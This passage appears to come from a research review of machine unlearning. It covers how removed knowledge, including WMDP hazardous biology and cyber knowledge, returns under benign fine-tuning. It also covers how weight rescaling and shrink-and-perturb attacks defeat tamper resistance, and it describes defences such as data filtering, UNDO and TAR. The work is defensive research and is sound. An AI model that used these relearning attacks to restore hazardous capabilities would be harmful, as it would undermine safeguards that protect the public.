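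| Weight Distortion, 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 84.5% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion, 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 86.0% | 89.6% |

One epoch of weight decay barely changes the network, so the first row shows roughly how the original performs. After one epoch of Weight Distortion, test accuracy was about nine points lower than that, and after fine-tuning it was still three to four points lower. The method's speed matters because 100 epochs of unlearning took about 2.5 hours and training the original took three, so a developer who needed 100 epochs might as well retrain without the forget set.

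Weight Distortion's test accuracy rose by more than five points during fine-tuning, so the network could still learn its old task. There is less evidence that Weight Dist Reg preserves the ability to learn. ResNets rescale the outputs of most layers to a standard size, so making the weights before such a step ten times larger moves them further from the original but leaves the answers practically unchanged. Each later training step then changes those weights by a smaller proportion, so a method that rewards distance could slow down all learning. Training the network on new classes would test this, but Siddiqui and colleagues did not do so. With settings copied from ResNet-18, Weight Dist Reg also lost its resistance to forgotten images returning on the larger ResNet-34.

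### Relearning book titles from other books

Language models show a similar effect. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Phi-1.5 on the full TOFU dataset, removed ten of the dataset's invented authors with gradient ascent, and then fine-tuned the model on questions that mentioned only one book by each of them. They then tested whether the model could name the authors' other books. In one example, the training questions mentioned *Promise by the Seine*, and after 30 steps the model correctly named *Le Petit Sultan* as another book by the same author.

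Their control was the original Phi-1.5, fine-tuned on the same questions but never on the full dataset.

| Fine-tuning steps | 15 | 30 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-learned control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unlearned model | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The control had also never seen the 190 retained authors, so it was not an exact match. But knowing about other invented authors would hardly help a model guess *Le Petit Sultan*. As with the images, the unlearned model recovered information that its new training data did not contain. Recovery fell after 30 steps as the model began to copy the wording of that data. At 48 steps it answered "Promise by the River Algiers".

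Hu and colleagues also removed hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on general background text after filtering out direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92. Unlearning with GD lowered the score to 1.29, and relearning raised it to 6.13. With NPO, relearning raised the score from 1.29 to 4.97.

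These numbers probably overstate how much hazardous knowledge came back. The unlearned models often produced gibberish, and any training on ordinary text might have made them fluent again. In Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent reduced the score on a general conversation test from 5.48 to 1.46, and relearning restored it to 5.51. On multiple-choice questions, which are less sensitive to fluency, a model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 24.7%, about the level of random guessing. It scored 25.1% after training on gibberish and 47.8% after training on relevant background text. Without a control model that never learned the hazardous knowledge, it is hard to say how much of that gain was recovered knowledge and how much was learned from the background text.

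RMU's results depended on the type of question. Benign relearning raised its multiple-choice score from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%, but its written answers hardly improved. When Hu and colleagues zeroed out the layer RMU had corrupted and then fine-tuned the model, the rating of the written answers rose to 4.84, compared with 2.24 without this step. The rest of the network had evidently kept much of the information needed to answer.

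### Why related text can bring back an answer

Hu and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of each token in a text can leave the association between two parts of it intact. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B on lists of common English names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared a varying number of times. They then had the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, and fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony".

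"Mark" also became more likely, although it did not appear in the new data. Recovery was easier when the original training had created a stronger association. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

They also tried lists of women's names, which didn't mention Anthony but led to 20% recovery, and Japanese text ending with "Anthony", which led to only 9%, no better than gibberish. The form of the text seems to have mattered, as well as the names in it.

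### Shared topic or shared sentence form?

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that a text's form matters more than its topic in restoring removed knowledge. They first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark on which texts on closer topics had led to more recovery. BLUR used one training pass through each text, so larger texts received more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, closely related texts lost most of their advantage. For questions about Harry Potter, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as the related material.

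That seems to conflict with the failure of gibberish in Hu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but the two studies used different measures. Yoon and colleagues compared the wording of a model's answers with the original model's, so a model that merely became fluent again could also score higher.

Yoon and colleagues used TOFU and Llama-2-7B in their main experiment. The target questions asked for an author's full name, such as that of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second set contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. To measure similarity of form, they divided the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another by the length of the longer sentence, then subtracted the result from 1. The second set was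 closer in form to the target questions, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.23 for the first.

Relearning on questions about other authors consistently restored more names than relearning on questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about other authors restored forgotten names within a few relearning steps, while questions about the forgotten authors restored none even after many. This is surprising because only the questions about the forgotten authors contain the missing names. A model that had never learned about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti could not get his name from questions about a writer born in Taipei, so the name must have come from structure that remained in the model after unlearning.

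One explanation is that unlearning mainly suppressed a type of answer. If the model learned not to complete sentences such as "The author's full name is", training on the same sentence with other names would teach it to complete them again for everyone. Yoon and colleagues also report that training on the second set changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the target questions would.

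The two sets also differ in other ways, though. Questions in the first set give a name and ask for a fact, while the target questions give facts and ask for a name, and language models often struggle to reverse a fact they learned in one direction. The first set is about authors in the forget set, while the second is about authors the model was supposed to retain, and practising retained examples was particularly effective in the image experiments. A set of name questions about newly invented authors would help separate the effect of question form from the effect of practice.

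Yoon and colleagues also propose paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning. They report that this suppresses benign relearning, speeds up forgetting and does less damage to the model's other abilities.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A language model that has never learned hazardous material should have no residual structure specific to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the pretraining data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than existing defences applied after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

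This is the closest example of a never-learned case at a realistic scale. It supports the residual-structure explanation, because models that had to learn the material from scratch resisted acquiring it for much longer than models that had learned and unlearned it. The resistance also does not depend on making the model a poor learner in general, although good scores on unrelated tasks only measure what a model can already do, not how well it learns. Testing its plasticity would require training filtered and unfiltered models on the same new subject. The drawback is that a developer must decide what to leave out before an expensive training run.

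### Can a never-learned model relearn quickly?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information from a model does not guarantee that recovering it will be slow. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are statistically independent. Their simplest example is a model with one weight, *a*, that outputs *aX*, where *X* is either −1 or 1 and is also the correct answer. At *a* = 0, the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. With the loss ½(*a* − 1)², one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 1 sets *a* to 1, after which the model is always correct.

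A variation in which the model outputs *abX* shows how resistance can come from lost plasticity. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the output is zero and one training step fixes it. If both weights are zero, the output is still zero, but so are both gradients, and the model can never learn the task by gradient descent. Comparing the two models' outputs would not reveal this difference.

Rosati and colleagues applied the argument to the *Deep Ignorance* models. A language model's attention heads compare words by multiplying a query by a key. Multiplying all the query weights by a number α and dividing the key weights by α leaves every product, and so every answer, unchanged, but it changes how the model trains. The gradients of the query weights become α times smaller, and a change of a given size in those weights has α times less effect. With plain gradient descent, the queries therefore learn α² times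 more slowly and the keys α² times faster, a factor of 64 when α = 8.

They trained the filtered and unfiltered models for 293 steps on 1,172 biology questions from WMDP, and tested them on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the number of steps to 60% accuracy on the training questions, which is the median.

| Model | α | Steps to 60% | Final training accuracy | Accuracy on other questions |
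|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. It could also make the unfiltered model look resistant. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was "simply artifacts of the parameterization".

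That conclusion is stronger than Rosati and colleagues' evidence supports. They compared a filtered model rescaled for speed with an unfiltered model at its normal scale, but did not test whether the unfiltered model would also learn faster at α = 8. By their own reasoning, an attacker will use the fastest version available, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model. Even the rescaled filtered model scored six points lower on the other questions, although with only 100 questions that gap could be due to chance. The training was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this training budget.

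The experiment does show that a few hundred training steps at one setting are a poor measure of resistance. In another test, the researchers gave a small news classifier a constant output and varied the scale of the signal that reached its trainable weights. The classifier typically needed one step to reach 70% accuracy at full scale and 306 steps at a fiftieth of that scale. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2,500 would restore the original speed exactly, so an attacker could easily remove this kind of resistance.

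### A control that learned faster than the unlearned model

Rosati and colleagues also ran a test with a control that had never learned the removed material. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news stories into four classes. They then made it unlearn two of the classes by pushing its activations on stories from those classes towards its activations on stories from the other two. Finally, they counted the training steps the model needed to tell the two unlearned classes apart again.

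The unlearned model took 252 steps on average to relearn the classes. A pretrained model that had never trained on the news task took 75, so the savings were 1 − 252/75, or about −2.4. By this measure, unlearning had made the classes harder to learn. But in one run, multiplying the query weights by 32 and dividing the key weights by 32 reduced the recovery time from 280 steps to 25 without changing the model's answers. That would put the savings at about 0.67.

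Neither figure establishes how much the model remembered. The control had not gone through unlearning or learned to recognise the two retained classes, and Rosati and colleagues did not rescale it. A fair test would use a matched control and try several scales and learning rates on both models. The control learned quickly even though it had never learned the forgotten images. Its speed came from pretraining, which had already taught it much of what the task requires, since a randomly initialised model failed to reach the target within 1,000 steps.

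### Retrained models as a target

Another objection concerns the goal of matching a retrained model. Developers usually train language models in several stages, such as pretraining, instruction following and mathematics. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that the order of these stages affects what unlearning does. Local methods, which use gradients only from the forget set, cannot in general reproduce the behaviour of a retrained model unless they take this order into account. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, the damage from unlearning to mathematical ability varied by more than 20% between models trained in the same stages but in different orders.

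A one-weight model that Rosati and colleagues use for a related point illustrates this. The model outputs its weight, which starts at 0. It trains once on a forget example whose answer is 1 and otherwise on examples whose answer is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight ends at 0.5 if the forget example comes last and at 0.125 if two other examples follow it. A model retrained without the forget example ends at 0 in both cases.

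Gradient ascent on the forget example pushes the weight away from 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step increases the weight's distance from 1 by 10%. The first model takes about seven steps to reach 0, but the second takes fewer than two, and seven steps would take it to about −0.7. The forget example alone does not determine when to stop. Training on retained examples as well would pull the weight back to 0.

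This result means that a single retrained model may be a misleading standard for a language model trained in stages. It does not undermine the image experiments, where the original network trained in a single stage and the methods could use the retain set. Researchers can also still use a retrained model to measure how fast removed content returns. Rosati and colleagues found that training order affects relearning too. Pythia-160M, a small language model, tended to recover a task faster when the same amount of training on that task had come later. A careful comparison would therefore use several controls trained in different orders and check whether the unlearned model falls outside their range.

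## Methods that keep networks trainable, and one that also removes knowledge

In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, forgotten images came back because unlearning had left something specific to them in the weights. Long training also tends to reduce a network's general ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new material. Some remedies for loss of plasticity partly reset the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues used much the same operation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) to keep removed skills from returning.

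### Networks that stop learning

Psychologists described loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that it can be severe in modern networks. They trained the same network on a long series of tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. It scored up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates worse.

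In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on five classes of small photographs, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they compared it with a control, a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network was more accurate at first but fell behind after 40 classes. At 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower.

A network can lose plasticity even when its task stays the same. When Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a surface with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt.

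Networks that had lost plasticity showed three changes. The first was that many units had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds it, so a dormant unit's outgoing weights barely learn. With the common ReLU activation, which turns negative inputs into zero, the unit's incoming weights also receive no gradient while its output is zero, so the unit may never recover.

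The weights had also grown, and large weights slow learning in layers that rescale their outputs. Third, stable rank, a measure of how varied the units' activity is, had fallen. If a hundred units rise and fall together, the next layer gets little more information from them than from one.

In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues report that before a network fails at a new task, the directions in which its loss curves noticeably have mostly disappeared, which makes gradient descent ineffective. This loss of curvature could be a consequence of the other three changes as well as a separate cause.

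In Dohare and colleagues' tests, some standard training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and normalisation, worsened networks' loss of the ability to learn. Language models usually use versions of both.

### Language models learning Vietnamese

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight GPT-style models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started the sequence again with new English text.

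After each cycle of eight languages, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded it, so Vietnamese stayed new to the main model. They recorded the copy's loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps and calculated the area under the resulting curve, which is smaller when the copy learns faster.

In this test, knowing more about other languages helps a model learn Vietnamese, while loss of plasticity hinders it. The two smallest models got worse immediately after the first cycle, but the 83-million-parameter model did so only after the seventh. The largest model's area first fell by more than 1.5%, then also began to rise.

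Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues took the lowest point of each model's curve as the onset of plasticity loss and fitted a formula to the results:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

*P* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the onset. The table shows the formula's predictions.

| Parameters | Training tokens before onset | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
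| 5 million | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 83 million | 230 billion | 2,800 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, so the delay grows slightly more slowly than model size. The last two rows are extrapolations from eight small models, two of which fit the formula poorly. They agree with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline after 2 trillion.

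Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too, so switching languages was not the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, compared with 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated.

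These effects are much smaller than the collapse in the image and robot experiments. The measure also compares each model with its own earlier state, so a model past the onset might still learn Vietnamese faster than a new model would.

None of the suspected causes explained the results. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, and its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Average weight size rose in the 53-million-parameter model while that model was still improving at Vietnamese, and fell for twelve cycles in the 106-million-parameter model while learning got worse. Some attention heads began to spread their attention almost evenly over the text, or to concentrate it on very few words, but these changes did not consistently coincide with the decline either.

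### Stronger weight decay in pretraining

Weight decay directly limits the growth of the weights. Language-model developers commonly use it with the AdamW optimiser, which first adjusts the weights θ according to the gradient and then subtracts γλθ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0004, a λ of 0.1 removes 0.004% of each weight per step, and a λ of 1.0 removes 0.04%. Over 2,500 steps, a weight that received no gradient would keep about 90% of its size with the weaker decay and 37% with the stronger, so strong decay gradually erases whatever training does not keep renewing.

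The usual weight decay in pretraining is 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is best for later learning by comparing models that differed only in this setting. They fine-tuned each model on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The last column of the table shows which setting gave the best results on the six tasks that required step-by-step reasoning.

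| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

These are the best of the values tried, which for the 4B model were only 0, 0.1 and 1.0. Still, in all five cases the best value for fine-tuning was above the default, and in four it was also above the best value for pretraining.

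In the longer-trained OLMo-2 model, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 improved learning on the new tasks and increased the pretraining loss only slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621. With λ at 1.0, the model still did better than the default after fine-tuning, but its pretraining loss was 2.706 and its average accuracy on five general tests before fine-tuning was 56% instead of 61%. The other models for which Han and colleagues report these scores roughly fit their claim that decay does not seem to affect performance before fine-tuning, but this model does not.

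The benefit also held across different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay values during fine-tuning. This matters because Rosati and colleagues showed that a model can look hard to train at one learning rate and easy at another.

It is less clear what stronger decay improves. Han and colleagues found that simple classifiers could identify a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from the activations of models with stronger decay. Fine-tuning may therefore start from better features, which would help most on tasks that use them. That would be a head start on certain tasks rather than a greater ability to learn in general, and accuracy after fine-tuning does not distinguish between the two.

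Stronger decay also roughly halved the rank of the matrices that attention heads use to compare words. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that falling rank harms plasticity, because Dohare and colleagues measured the variety in the units' activity rather than the rank of the weight matrices. A network could have lower-rank attention weights and still have varied activity.

Han and colleagues' models were also far from the point where Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula predicts that plasticity loss begins, as even the longest-trained one had seen only about a tenth of the necessary tokens. Their results therefore show that weight decay can improve learning in models that have probably not yet lost plasticity, but they don't show that it prevents the later loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest stronger weight decay as a remedy, but they used a value of 0.1 throughout.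 Han and colleagues list weight decay's effect on much larger models as an open question in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026).

### Resetting little-used units

L2 regularisation, a close relative of weight decay, kept Dohare and colleagues' image network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. They got better results with continual backpropagation, which resets individual units. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm updates a score for every hidden unit based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are. It then gives a tiny proportion of the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero.

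Because of those zeros, a new unit does not disrupt the network's outputs before training makes it useful. The algorithm also exempts new units from resetting for a while, because their low scores would otherwise trigger another reset immediately.

In the experiment with 100 classes, continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity. It also worked well for the walking robot, but only with slight L2 regularisation. Without the regularisation, performance depended heavily on the exact settings.

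Dohare and colleagues did not test unlearning, so their algorithm's effect on removed knowledge is conjecture. If unlearning silences the units that held the removed content, the algorithm will tend to select those units and erase what they stored. But if those units also support other knowledge, they will stay active and the removed content may survive. A developer would need to test this for each unlearning method.

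### Shrink-and-perturb

Shrink-and-perturb changes all the weights at once. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, proposed it for networks whose training data arrive in batches over time. Continuing to train the old network on the enlarged dataset gave worse results than starting again, even though the old network already knew much of the data. Their solution was to shrink the weights towards zero and add a little noise before each new round of training. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) gives the formula as

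θ_new = λθ + γθ_init

Here λ is the fraction of the old weights θ to keep (not the strength of weight decay), θ_init is a fresh set of random starting weights, and γ is the fraction of θ_init to add. Setting λ = 1 and γ = 0 leaves the network unchanged, while λ = 0 and γ = 1 replaces it with a new one.

A small example shows why shrinking can help. In a network with three layers of weights, ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6³, or about 0.22, and leaves their order unchanged. If the right answer leads its only rival by 5 points before shrinking, the odds in its favour are about 148 to 1. Afterwards, the lead is 1.08 points and the odds are about 3 to 1. The network gives the same answer but is much less certain, so familiar examples have a higher loss and produce larger gradients. Ash and Adams found that shrinking balanced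 the influence of old and new data on training.

The example also shows that shrinking alone may erase nothing, since every feature in that network survives, including any that unlearning left behind. Shrinking does more damage in a transformer because an attention score depends on the product of query and key weights. Keeping 75% of each reduces the score to about 56% and makes attention less focused.

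Dohare and colleagues used a version that shrinks the weights and adds noise at every training step. It kept the network learning throughout the two-class tasks. In the experiment with 100 classes, it reduced but did not eliminate the loss of plasticity.

### Two students with the same teacher

Lee and colleagues asked what makes a removed skill return quickly. They used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's output probabilities. If the teacher gives a token the probability *p* and the student gives it *q*, the loss is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

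They first trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, the skill they wanted to remove. As a control that never learned Korean, they trained a model of the same design on only the English, which they call the oracle. They then distilled the oracle into two students using both English and Korean text. One student started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights.

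Both students came to match the oracle's outputs almost exactly, so a behavioural test would have found no Korean ability in either. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at ten different learning rates and recorded the best result at each point. The student that started from the reference model learned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle.

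The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the reference model had learned all four basic operations and the oracle had learned only addition and subtraction. The student that started with the old weights regained multiplication and division much faster.

This is strong evidence that the reference model's weights still held much of what it needed for Korean, even though imitating a model with no knowledge of Korean had changed its behavior. The evidence is especially useful because the students' outputs agreed with each other.

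General plasticity could still explain some of the advantage. A model that has learned two languages may be better at learning any further language, and this student had received more training than the other. Lee and colleagues could have checked whether the advantage applied only to Korean by training all three models on a third language, such as Vietnamese.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who already had an oracle would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with a model trained with an ordinary unlearning method. They tried GD, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget-set text. They then distilled each unlearned model into a student with random weights.

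The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and some were almost as slow as the control. The result depended on how well the first step worked. In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt left the teacher with about 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student trained from that teacher was less resistant to relearning.

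The unlearning step needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the distillation can use unlabelled text. Leaving the unwanted text out of distillation may not be enough if the teacher hasn't gone through unlearning first. In *distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong discussion of the work, one of the researchers describes a preliminary test of this. The student still acquired the unwanted skill, apparently from the probabilities that the teacher gave to tokens in the remaining text.

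### Damaging the network and repairing it

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and *N* is a set of random starting weights, the student begins with

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

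α controls the amount of damage and β the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student keeps 40% of each weight and adds 6% of a random one. Distillation then repairs the student by training it to match the unlearned model's outputs.

This is the shrink-and-perturb formula with λ = 1 − α and γ = αβ. Lee and colleagues cite Ash and Adams for the shrinking step and elsewhere in the paper call the operation "shrink-perturb", but they use it to destroy what the old weights stored, not to help the network learn new tasks. Their method also resembles Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Distortion, which does not shrink the weights or use a teacher.

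To see how much damage was necessary, Lee and colleagues kept MaxEnt as the unlearning method, fixed β at 0.1 and varied α from 0.1 to 0.8. They distilled each student until it had regained at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained skill, or until it had gone through the pretraining data once. They then scored its resistance to relearning as

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_control − P_unlearned)

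where *P* is performance on the removed skill after relearning. A score of 0 means that UNDO added nothing to the original unlearning, and 1 means that the model resisted as well as one that had never learned the skill.

More damage made the models more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already had a noticeable effect, while the arithmetic models needed at least 0.55. At an α of 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for the language models and 20% for the arithmetic models. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the control with 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

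When Lee and colleagues varied both settings for the language models, the amount of noise, β, had a much smaller effect than α. Noise at a tenth or a twentieth of the usual starting size generally worked as well as noise at full size. Most of the benefit seems to come from shrinking the weights and then retraining the network with a teacher model that lacks the removed skill.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion called these results underwhelming, because reaching even 50% resistance took around 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. One of the researchers replied that they had tested against an unusually strong attacker. Another suspected that the small models had received too little pretraining, which would make distillation's relative compute use look high. A developer who already plans to distil a model for other reasons would also need much less extra compute.

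### Results on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a released model with about 2 billion parameters, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They first applied MaxEnt or RMU, then shrank the weights by 25% without adding noise and distilled the model. UNDO made the removed knowledge return more slowly for every combination of topic and unlearning method.

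But the model's MMLU score fell by an average of 4.9%, and other defences achieved a similar balance between general knowledge and resistance. Gemma-2-2B was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, whereas the repair used only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. This was too few to repair greater damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After distillation, the score was 49% with α at 0.25, 37% at 0.35 and 25%, no better than guessing, at 0.6.

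The results for small models may therefore give a better idea of what a well-funded developer could achieve, but Lee and colleagues could not test this prediction on Gemma because they lacked the original pretraining data and enough compute.

### Does a more trainable network relearn faster?

A network with random weights can learn new tasks and contains no residual structure. The student that started from random weights learned a retained skill but was still slow to acquire the removed one. So a high capacity for learning does not by itself make removed content faster to relearn.

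Resetting can reduce savings to about zero, but a network that remains a good learner will still learn the removed content from scratch if someone supplies enough examples. One of the researchers notes in the LessWrong discussion that even the arithmetic control reached 50% on multiplication and division during the simulated attack. For the removed content to return more slowly than it would be learned from scratch, the network would have to resist learning that content in particular.

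Shrink-and-perturb, a partial reset, helped Dohare and colleagues' image networks keep learning, and a similar operation in UNDO, Lee and colleagues' method, helped language models resist relearning removed knowledge. These results suggest that one treatment could plausibly do both, and they count against the idea that removed knowledge must return faster in a more trainable network. But Dohare and colleagues made small changes at every training step, while UNDO makes one large change followed by a long repair, and neither study measured both outcomes in the same network.

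Lee and colleagues' test of different values of α comes closest, because it varies the strength of the reset while keeping the unlearning method fixed, and measures relearning. It does not measure how well the models learn an unrelated task. More heavily damaged models were also distilled for longer, which might have made them more resistant to relearning. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the student that started from the undamaged reference weights relearned quickly even after a full round of distillation.

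Shrink-and-perturb can also help an attacker. Lee and colleagues included attacks that shrank the weights by 5% and added a little noise before relearning. RepNoise, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content, was much more vulnerable to this attack than to others. Perhaps RepNoise had left the weights in a state where training was slow, and the small reset restored normal learning, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. A defender who measures resistance only from the released weights could miss an attack that takes little compute.

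There is even less evidence about weight decay and unit resets. Dohare, Han, Hernandez-Garcia and their colleagues did not remove knowledge from their networks, and Lee and colleagues did not vary weight decay or reset individual units, so none of these studies shows how either technique affects relearning when the unlearning method stays the same.

Han and colleagues' results suggest that stronger weight decay could make unlearning either more or less durable. Models with stronger decay fitted their training data less closely, and earlier work cited in the paper found that weight decay made models forget individual benchmark questions. Such models might store less detail that unlearning could fail to remove. But Han and colleagues also found that models that learned new tasks better sometimes retained less of their earlier ability. If a model loses the effects of unlearning as easily as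 it loses other earlier training, stronger decay could make removed content return sooner.

Researchers could settle this by pretraining two models, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 1.0, then teaching both the same invented authors and removing some of them with the same method. They would count the steps each model needed to relearn the removed authors and to learn new ones of similar difficulty. Each model would also need a control pretrained with the same decay but never taught the removed authors. If the model with stronger decay learned the new authors faster but had lower savings on the removed ones, both trainability and resistance to relearning would have improved.

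## Training a model against its own future fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues damaged a network and then repaired it before any attempt to recover the removed skill. Other defences train the model to withstand later fine-tuning. One simulates relearning during training and penalises any removed knowledge that returns. Another adds a penalty meant to stop ordinary fine-tuning from disturbing the removal.

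### Task blocking

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson and Mitchell, 2022) set the goal that most of this work still follows, which is to train a model so that it is hard to adapt to harmful tasks but still performs well on desirable ones. The paper proposed this as task blocking, a form of selective resistance applied to whole tasks. The main safeguards against misuse at the time were policy tools, such as restricted access to models and export controls, and Henderson and Mitchell wanted technical ones as well.

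Meta-learned adversarial censoring builds on meta-learning, which usually searches for starting weights from which a little further training works well. For the harmful task, the algorithm instead searches for starting weights from which such training works poorly. The first experiments used small BERT-style models.

### Rehearsing relearning with TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) extended the approach to larger language models with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR is designed to resist an attacker who can change the weights freely but has limited compute, such as enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning.

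TAR starts with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. It then repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. The inner loop copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. It draws these simulated attacks from several kinds of training data.
2. The program measures a tamper-resistance loss on the copy, using text from the forget set.
3. The outer loop changes the original model to lower that loss, while also keeping a retain loss low. The copy is no longer needed.

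The objective is to find weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, E is the average over attacks, and the two λ values balance the terms. The retain loss combines the usual language-modelling loss on retained text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those of the model TAR started from.

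The copy's weights depend on the original's through 64 training steps, so computing the exact gradient takes a lot of computation. If attack(θ) = θ + δ(θ), where δ is the total change made by the attack, the exact gradient is (I + ∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ*g*, where *g* is the gradient of L_TR at the copy's weights. TAR avoids much of this computation by dropping ∂δ/∂θ and applying *g* directly to the original, but this leaves out how a different starting point would change the course of the attack.

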